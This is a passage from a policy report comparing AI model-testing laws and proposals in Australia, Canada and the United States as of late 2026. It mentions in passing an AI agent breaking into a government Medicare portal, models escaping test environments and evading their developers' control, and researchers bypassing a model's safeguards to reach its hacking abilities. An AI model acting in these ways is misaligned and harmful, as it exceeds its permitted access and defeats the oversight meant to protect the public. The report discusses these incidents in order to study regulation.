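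**Penalties.** Albanese promised "significant penalties" without giving a figure. The criminal offences are a separate question, which officials are still studying.

Sources disagree about the timetable. The official position, from the Prime Minister's July release, is that the standards are "expected to be legislated early next year", meaning early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the government would introduce the bill then, so Parliament might not pass it until later. In November, EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the bill, and Reuters reported that the frontier duties would be part of the AI legislation planned for 2027.

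The government set its official timetable before it added those duties. Rules for evaluating a frontier model are harder to draft than rules for the water use of data centres, so that part could take longer. The government has not said how soon after the law passes the duties would apply.

### The rules that already apply

The existing rules most specific to AI services come from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft codes for their members, and the commissioner can make them enforceable by registering them. If a code isn't good enough, the commissioner can write a binding standard instead. In March 2026, the commissioner was enforcing new codes for AI and investigating deepfake abuse involving xAI's chatbot Grok, according to The Daily Perspective's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Gamble Outpaces Its Safety Framework*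 (2026).

The codes and standards deal with harmful online material, such as images of child sexual abuse or pornography that children can access. The checks a developer makes to comply with them therefore concern what its service produces or shows to users, and it could meet every requirement without finding out whether its model can hack a government portal.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also state in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely notes that having a human review the program's output doesn't remove the duty. A bank that uses a program to help decide who gets a loan would have to disclose this, but the rule would not require it to test the program.

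The government has also released a draft bill for a digital duty of care, which would make online services responsible for reducing foreseeable harm to their users.

### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government set up the institute to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute is part of the industry department and, as of July 2026, had only recently gained a general manager. Charlton expected it to help identify where Australia needed more regulation, according to The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*.

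The institute currently needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, as does its much larger British counterpart. The proposed law would change this if it gave the institute a right of access.

This would also change its relationship with developers. In the rapid review, PM&C wanted closer cooperation with them, including staff exchanges, and recommended encouraging them to train models in Australia to give the government more leverage. An institute that borrows experts from OpenAI one year and assesses OpenAI's model the next would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, but it may struggle to recruit enough skilled testers any other way.

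The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised a related concern in its publication Information Age. It wants the government to set skill requirements for people who test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society's members would benefit from such jobs, but the question is fair, and it also applies to the EU's AI Office.

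### Objections from industry and from supporters of the guardrails

Much of the industry's criticism dates from the debate over the 2024 guardrails. Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* describes a submission in which an industry association complained about the growing number of AI laws and Australia's plan to regulate high-risk models. The article links such complaints to the risk of a trade war with the United States and presents a safety institute as a way for Australia to protect its interests without that political risk. This argument is weaker if the same institute runs compulsory tests on American companies' models.

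The economic objection to regulation is that it could slow AI adoption. The Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add 4.3% to labour productivity and A$116 billion to GDP. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* calls these figures speculative and argues that they omit the costs of misuse and regulatory failure. It adds that companies hold back from AI partly because they don't know what compliance requires. On that view, clear rules could speed up adoption, but not vague ones such as an undefined duty for "frontier" companies.

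The government likewise presents the six duties as a way to build trust and attract investment. The British government, by contrast, has refused to legislate on the grounds that Britain could lose access to the best models if it required tests. Australia is a smaller market than Britain, so the risk is at least as serious there. No developer has yet had to decide how to respond, because the duties are still only proposals.

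Others think the government is doing too little. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The failure-to-prevent offence would only partly satisfy this demand, since the review describes it as an offence by the company.

Fraser (2026), a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the government's renewed interest in July but found no plan connecting its priorities, which included the digital duty of care, privacy reform and safety at work. Fraser also noted that consumer risks had become a priority only months after the Treasury had judged existing consumer law broadly adequate for AI. The November announcement promised a regulator, which addressed one of Fraser's complaints, that nobody was clearly in charge. But the regulator would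 supervise frontier companies, and responsibility for other AI would remain divided.

For those who wanted to keep the 2024 guardrails, the new plan therefore replaces only part of what was abandoned. If Parliament passes it, OpenAI will have to let outsiders evaluate its models. A company that sells triage software to hospitals or lending software to banks will have no new duty to test anything unless it is also a frontier developer. These simpler systems already affect Australians' lives, and a hospital's triage program can still rank patients wrongly even if it is built on a well-tested frontier model.

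## Canada: a failed AI act and a bill on chatbots

As of 5 December 2026, no Canadian law requires a developer to test an AI model or to let anyone else test it. The government proposed such a duty in 2023 as part of a general AI act, but the act died in Parliament in January 2025. A House of Commons committee is examining a newer bill, C-34, which would require the operators of popular chatbots to protect users from certain harms. As introduced, the bill doesn't expressly require operators to test their chatbots.

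Two narrower sets of rules deal with testing more directly. Federal departments must test the systems that help them make decisions, and from May 2027 the bank regulator will expect all the financial institutions it supervises to check the models they use. Both apply to organisations that use AI, so they affect developers only through their customers.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

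The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have reformed privacy law. AIDA would have applied to "high-impact" systems, a term to be defined in later regulations. The company responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and monitor whether its measures worked. The minister could have ordered an audit of a company suspected of breaking the rules, and stopped the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

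ChatGPT came out five months later, and AIDA had no separate rules for general-purpose systems. In November 2023, the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent MPs amendments to fill this gap. The amendments listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring and health care, much as the EU does for high-risk systems. They would also have required anyone making a general-purpose system available for the first time to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, take measures to reduce the risks, and test whether those measures worked.

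Suppose a developer found that its chatbot would explain how to make a poison gas, and trained it to refuse. The amendments would have required the developer to test the refusals before release, for instance by disguising the request as a chemistry exercise. But because the duty was to test the safeguards, a developer that had overlooked a danger might not have tested for it.

The duty had no compute threshold, so it would have covered small general-purpose systems as well as frontier models. The EU requires adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk. Regulations would have had to set most of the practical details of the Canadian duty.

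A company that broke its duties would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For the most serious offences, such as releasing a system knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, if it then did, the maximum would have been C$25 million or 5%. Individuals could have gone to prison for almost five years.

The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had the session of Parliament ended, which cancelled every bill that had not yet become law. C-27 had been in trouble long before that. Critics complained that the government had drafted AIDA with little public consultation, had left too much to regulations, and had put a minister who promoted the AI industry in charge of policing it. The committee examining the bill started with the privacy reforms and stalled on them.

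Mark Carney's government, which won the election in April 2025, did not bring AIDA back. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country would put less emphasis on regulation. A year later, the government moved to regulate AI again, but through a bill mainly about social media.

### Which chatbots Bill C-34 covers

The government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the text as introduced, defines a chatbot service as an AI system that meets five conditions:

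1. It communicates over the internet.
2. The public in Canada can use it through a website or an application.
3. It answers in a conversational, human-like way.
4. Someone could use it to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy.
5. Its developer or operator has not fully scripted its answers.

The fourth condition depends on what the system can do, whatever its maker intended. A general assistant such as ChatGPT would therefore probably count, even if most people use it to write emails. The government could exempt systems that serve only a specified purpose, and these might include a shop's customer service bot.

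The duties would apply only to regulated services. A chatbot would be regulated if it had a "significant number of users", a threshold the cabinet would set by regulation, or if the cabinet designated it because it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. Until the cabinet makes these regulations, the bill would not cover any chatbot. The law firm Osler writes in *Bill C-34 at a glance* that the precise scope of the whole bill will remain unknown until draft regulations come out.

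A trigger based on user numbers is poorly suited to requiring testing before release. A new chatbot has no users at launch, so its operator would normally have no duties until the chatbot became popular. But an operator that put a new model into an already popular chatbot would have duties from the start.

The bill also doesn't cover models themselves. A developer that only publishes a model's weights isn't running a chatbot service, and a company would have no duties for a model it uses only internally, like the OpenAI agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a Substack commentary by arcanistzed, adds that the bill doesn't clearly cover AI that people use through a device. A talking toy, for example, could form the same kind of relationship with a child as a chatbot on a website.

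### The duty to act responsibly

Operators of regulated chatbots would have a "duty to act responsibly", which the bill breaks down into specific obligations. The word "test" appears in none of them, but some would be hard to meet without testing.

| Obligation | What a useful test might look like |
|---|---|
| Take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content | Try to get hate speech or sexual images of children past the filters |
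| Interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people | Check whether the chatbot recognises indirect statements as well as explicit ones |
| Take adequate measures to reduce the risk of listed harmful behaviours | Simulate weeks of conversation with a lonely user and look for manipulation |
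| Give users a way to report problems and a person to contact | Little testing needed |

The harmful behaviours include pretending to be human, posing as a doctor or lawyer, and encouraging suicide or violence. They also include using manipulative techniques to create an emotional attachment that may lead the user to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality.

The bill's closest equivalent to a testing duty is the digital safety plan, which each operator would have to publish and submit to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. In the plan, the operator must assess the risks, describe its measures, assess how effective they are, and give the indicators it used to judge their effectiveness.

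The operator would choose those indicators. For example, an operator that installs a filter for messages about suicide could report that complaints about such conversations fell from 400 to 300 in six months. Or it could send the chatbot 1,000 simulated messages from people in distress and report that the filter missed 80. Only the second is a test, and it gives much better evidence of how well the filter works, because many people in a crisis will never file a complaint. Either might satisfy the bill as introduced, unless the commission decided that the first was too weak to show that the measures were adequate.

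The plan must also summarise any research done by or for the operator on harmful content, harmful behaviour or risky design features. This would probably include the findings of any tests the operator ran. The requirement could discourage a cautious company from looking for problems, because it would have to report what it found but would have nothing to summarise if it did no research.

The cabinet could make the duty stricter by regulation. It could require more information in the plan, such as the results of particular tests, and it could prescribe measures to reduce the risks. The government could argue that those measures include testing, because nobody can reliably reduce a risk without measuring it, though an operator might object that a test only measures a risk.

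Like Australia's online safety codes, the duty concerns what a chatbot tells its users and how it treats them, so it leaves out much of what frontier testing looks for. Instructions for making a biological weapon could count as terrorism content if they helped someone plan an attack for a political, religious or ideological purpose, but might not if the attacker's motive was purely personal. Hacking is not on the list of harmful behaviours. The cabinet could add behaviours to the list, but an operator could argue that hacking doesn't belong there because all the existing ones concern the chatbot's treatment of people.

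### What the commission could see and order

The commission would receive the public version of the safety plan and material that operators may keep from the public, such as trade secrets and an inventory of the data behind the plan. It could also demand the information it needs to decide whether a chatbot has enough users to be regulated. Sections 48 to 58, which contain the chatbot duties and the rules on safety plans, don't mention access to the underlying model. The commission would thus start from the operator's account of its own product. The EU's AI Office does the same, but it also has an explicit power to evaluate the model.

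The commission would act mainly through binding orders, and the duty to act responsibly includes complying with certain orders. If a safety plan showed that a chatbot often missed signs of a crisis, the commission could presumably order the operator to improve its safeguards.

A company that broke the rules would risk a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). The figures are the same for a breach of duty under AIDA. Criminal fines could reach C$20 million or 5%, according to Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. The revenue of the whole corporate group counts, so a company couldn't lower its maximum fine by running its chatbot through a small subsidiary.

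In September, Solomon promised that the regulator could hold companies to account "with billions of dollars in fines". Only the largest companies could face fines that large, because a 3% penalty reaches C$1 billion when a group's revenue is about C$33 billion.

The law firm BD&P notes in *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* that the bill includes a due diligence defence. In general, this protects a company that can show it took reasonable care to avoid the breach. The defence may be the bill's strongest incentive to test. If a chatbot harmed someone, an operator with records of thorough tests could use them as evidence of reasonable care, and would have a much stronger case than one that had never tested its crisis safeguards.

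### Progress through Parliament

The House of Commons debated C-34 over several days in October and sent it to its heritage committee. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December, only one day of testimony remained and MPs were due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the Commons and go through the Senate.

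The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments succeed. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, repeatedly said he was open to changes, though MediaPolicy.ca comments that ministers always say this and rarely mean it.

Most of the argument has been about other parts of the bill, especially the definition of online hate and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which doesn't cover chatbots. So the chatbot duties could become law after relatively little public debate.

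Even after the bill passes, the duties may take a long time to have any effect, because the commission doesn't exist yet. Geist quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that, by the government's estimates, the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could make rules or issue guidance. If the bill became law in June 2027, for example, the commission might not be ready until December 2028.

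### What critics find missing

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill "an important first step" if the government implements it well. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Tessari L'Allié wanted the law to force chatbots to recognise signs of mental distress, point the user to help and end the conversation. The bill already requires much of this when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. It is less clear about users who show distress without mentioning suicide, and these cases are also the hardest to test for.

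Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, worried about chatbots that agree with whatever the user says, which can be dangerous for people with delusions. The bill covers manipulation that creates an emotional attachment, but a chatbot could reinforce a delusion without any attachment, just by agreeing with the user. Regulations could add this behaviour to the list, and evaluators could test for it by stating false beliefs to the chatbot and recording how often it endorses them.

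The Canadian Press also reports that Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died by suicide in 2025, is suing OpenAI in California over her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT. Carrier wants the court to order the company to undergo independent safety audits, which the chatbot duties in C-34 don't expressly require. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Critics also say the bill is vague. It requires operators to take "adequate" measures, but arcanistzed says the chatbot duties need clearer criteria for what is adequate. For example, it is unclear under the bill whether a filter that misses 8% of messages about suicide would pass. Geist criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. One MP defended this by claiming that a bill settling them all would be 1,500 pages long.

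Leaving technical details to regulations makes some sense, because ministers can update them faster than Parliament can amend an act. But when a bill contains almost no criteria, MPs have to approve duties without being able to judge how demanding they are. AIDA drew the same criticism. Parliament could reduce the problem without writing a 1,500-page act, for instance by requiring operators to test their crisis safeguards and letting the commission decide how.

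The bill leaves much to operators, including when to contact the police. The Government of Canada (2026) announced that chatbot companies would have to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in crisis situations. The bill itself requires a safety plan to describe the operator's criteria, "if any", for alerting the police to a risk of serious violence. A company with no criteria could apparently say so and still comply with this part of the bill.

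### Rules for federal departments and banks

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal government's operations, has had a *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since 2019. The directive binds federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people or businesses, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

Before using such a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that rates the system's potential harm on a four-level scale. It must also test the data and the model for unintended bias and other flaws that could make decisions unfair, and monitor the results afterwards. From the second level up, outside experts or specialists from elsewhere in government must review the system.

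Suppose a department buys a program that flags suspicious benefit claims. It might test the program on 10,000 past claims and find that it flags honest recent immigrants twice as often as other honest applicants. The department would have to address this before using the program on new claims. If the program is proprietary, the department must also secure the right to access and test it for purposes such as audits and court cases.

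The directive places no duty on the developer of that program. The developer has to cooperate only if it wants the contract, and it could sell the same program untested to a private insurer. The directive is an internal government rule, so a department that ignores it faces administrative consequences, not a fine.

For banks and insurers, the main rule is Guideline E-23 on model risk, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). Model risk is the danger of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. OSFI published the current version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated financial institutions and explicitly includes AI. A 2017 version already covers banks and other deposit-taking institutions.

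Under the new guideline, an institution should keep an inventory of its models and rate the risk of each. People who didn't develop a model should review it before use, and the institution should then monitor the model's performance. This work should be more thorough for riskier models. The same expectations apply to models the institution buys from someone else.

Few banks would ignore an OSFI guideline, because OSFI supervises them closely and can demand changes or restrict their business. But a guideline is not a statute, and OSFI doesn't fine a bank simply for departing from one.

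The guideline gives banks a reason to press their suppliers for test results. A small company selling credit-scoring software may have to provide them or lose the sale. A bank has less bargaining power with a frontier developer that has many thousands of other customers. The bank can check how well a general-purpose model summarises loan applications, but it has little reason to check whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. So neither the directive nor the guideline replaces a testing duty for developers.

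### Voluntary commitments and the safety institute

For developers, Canada relies on voluntary measures. In September 2023, the government launched a code of conduct for advanced generative AI as a stopgap until AIDA took effect. Signatories, among them Cohere, the country's best-known developer of large language models, commit to assessing cybersecurity risks and to testing their systems before release with a variety of methods, including adversarial testing. For systems available to the public, the code also calls for outside audits before release.

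On paper, this voluntary code is more specific about testing than C-34 or even AIDA. But no regulator checks whether signatories keep their promises, and companies are free not to sign. Because AIDA failed, this stopgap remains in place with no law to replace it.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, funds and carries out research on AI risks. It also works with similar institutes abroad, including on joint tests of models. Like its British and Australian counterparts, it has no legal right to examine a developer's model. In 2026, the government began trying to set up an international AI safety body. Such a body might develop tests that several countries could share, but developers would have to put their models through them only if national laws or the developers' own agreements required it.

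The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies the bill by arguing that voluntary action by online services is no longer enough, given how widespread, fast-moving and serious online harms have become. Ministers have not yet drawn the same conclusion about testing frontier models.

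## United States: state disclosure laws and federal pressure to test

As of 5 December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to test its models to an official standard or to let outsiders test them. California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what they find. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

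The federal government tests models only if developers agree. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. That gives other developers a strong reason to cooperate. Bills that would make testing mandatory are pending in Massachusetts and, since 7 December, in California. Members of Congress have also made three proposals.

### What California's SB 53 requires

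SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

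Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Suppose a start-up raised $2 billion, spent most of it on one enormous training run and earned only $100 million. It would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but not a risk assessment.

The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

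- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Large-scale manipulation, which signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess, is not on the list.

A large developer has to produce four kinds of document:

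| Document | When | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year | The public | How the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and how it uses outside evaluators |
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved |
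| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | What happened, and whether it involved internal use |

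The developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the published documents, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The rules on internal use fill a gap in the EU's law. A Californian developer that uses a powerful model for months without releasing it must still explain in its framework how it manages the risks, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

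### Why SB 53 is mainly a duty to disclose

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so they must run any tests they promise in them. But the law sets no minimum for the number, type or difficulty of tests, and it does not specify any result that would prevent a release.

For example, a developer that promises independent biologists six weeks with each new model breaks the law if it allows them only two, but a rival that never promised outside evaluation complies if it reports that no outsiders took part.

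The first developer could also change its promise. It has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and justify the change. It could therefore shorten the biologists' visit, release the model and explain the new policy almost a month later. The transparency report would summarise the assessment the developer carried out, but readers might not notice what was missing.

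SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This gives published test results some legal weight. But the law doesn't give the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services the right to run their own tests on a model, so a false result could be hard to detect without a whistleblower. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach.

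Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue. The EU can fine a company with annual revenue of €20 billion up to €600 million.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act largely follow the Californian model. The main differences are these:

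| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original act, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

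The state's Department of Financial Services can write and enforce rules under the act, while California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power. This may be the most important difference for testing, because the department might, for example, specify how much detail a developer has to give about its tests.

Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), though the audit covers compliance, not the models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that only the whistleblower rules and a duty to make disclosures to the state start in 2027. As in California, only the attorney general can enforce the act, but the fines for repeat violations are higher than California's, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

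Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models throughout the country. On testing, however, that standard only requires disclosure.

### California's plans for mandatory tests

On 18 November 2026, California's government recommended going much further. The state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and release. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

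*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A framework that a developer writes for itself offers limited protection against such incidents if the developer doesn't foresee them.

California already has two new laws governing AI evaluators and auditors. Under SB 813, which Newsom recently signed, the state will establish a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. As the governor's office describes them, neither law obliges a frontier developer to hire an evaluator or auditor. The recommendations would add that obligation.

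Legislators introduced the first bills to follow up the recommendations on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill texts, summarises the two main ones:

- **AB 1**, the ASSURE Act, would revise SB 53 and place "embedded evaluators" inside frontier companies. It would also strengthen enforcement and lower the compute threshold to 10^25.
- **SB 27**, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing power that developers spend on AI research and development. It would set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research.

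AB 1 is the more important bill for testing. Evaluators who work inside a company could examine a model during training and internal use, whereas a visiting evaluator who arrives two weeks before release would see only the finished version. But they could also grow too close to the company's staff, so their independence would need protection. The lower threshold matches the EU's and would cover models trained with as little as a tenth of the computation that SB 53 requires.

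SB 27 aims mainly to slow the development of more powerful models. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27's key provisions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring both, which is rare. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any bill that passes.

### The Massachusetts provision

Massachusetts could have a testing duty sooner. In July 2026, the state Senate added AI rules to a large economic development bill. *Economic Development Bill*, a page by state senator Will Brownsberger, lists amendment 471, on independent verification, among the adopted amendments.

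The amendment as offered, in Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large frontier developers to have outsiders evaluate their models at least once every 120 days. The process would work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a risk report and updates it at least every 180 days. The report covers the models it has released and any internal model that is materially more capable.
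2. Within 30 days of each report, the developer engages one or more outside evaluators.
3. The evaluators assess every type of catastrophic risk. They also assess how far the models can automate AI research, and whether this makes the risks greater or harder to control.
4. They review the developer's report and state whether they disagree with any of its claims.
5. They publish their findings within 30 days of delivering them to the developer, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

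The evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted documents. The developer would also have to give reasonable answers to their questions. A separate annual audit would check compliance with most of the other rules.

This is much closer to a testing duty than anything in SB 53, but the amendment doesn't specify which tests evaluators must run and doesn't tie the evaluation to a release. A model launched the day after one evaluation could be in use for almost four months before the next. A bad result wouldn't stop the developer from selling the model, although the developer would have to link to the evaluators' public report from its own website.

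Evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, but the developer can pay them at market rates if no other funding exists. Payment must not depend on the result. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would probably fail the independence test, and few firms can do this work. The amendment therefore calls for the attorney general to set qualification standards, explore licensing and help new evaluators get started. It also proposes pooled funding, which would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they assess.

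PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports the provision, while OpenAI objects to the AI language. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state-level safeguards in the country.

The provision may never become law. The House version of the bill, which passed by 148 votes to 2, contains no rules on frontier AI. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers had been working on a compromise since 30 July but had not reached one by 3 December. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January 2027. The amendment's earliest start date for evaluations is 1 January, so legislators may also have to change the timetable.

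### The federal voluntary framework

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

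The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government can help choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer than the partners for access.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Some critics of the draft feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The final order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

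According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The focus on hacking creates a further gap, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking might not be covered.

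Three days after the signing, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had created the basis for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory. A week later, the government showed that it could pressure a developer without a mandatory framework.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic replied that it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, and disabled the models for all users.

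Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that the government acted after a US company raised concerns about the models' safeguards. Researchers had found a way around the safeguards that gave unrestricted access to the models' hacking abilities. The models could find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them.

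Adversarial testing thus appears to have led to the withdrawal, but not under any testing law. No published rule specified how well the safeguards had to resist attack, who should check them or how Anthropic could show that it had fixed the problem.

The controls ended in stages. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

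The legal basis was unusual. The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on rules against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown identifies several novelties:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- It treated remote access to a model as an export, although official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken a different view of remote access to software.
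- It applied rules about particular countries, including China and Russia, to foreign persons everywhere.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

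### Does federal pressure amount to licensing?

OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, at the government's request but without a formal order. On 26 June, it offered the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

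In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the earlier article for the Center for American Progress, arguing there that the steps together created such a system, though no single step did. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. A developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request.

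The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had made much the same argument in June.

The June events are good evidence of pressure but weaker evidence of a testing duty, because no law requires developers to submit models and the public doesn't know what the government tests. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

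This secrecy leaves developers without the published criteria and way to appeal that a normal licensing system has, so they can't tell whether officials held back a model because of a test result or for political reasons. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose some of its early access even though Britain has passed no testing law.

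The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

### Three proposals in Congress

The AI news outlet Transformer compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

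Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the government the most direct control over releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The EU's rules let the developer decide whether to release a model, and the regulator can step in later.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could still block a dangerous model, but a developer might struggle to predict which test results would lead to a block.

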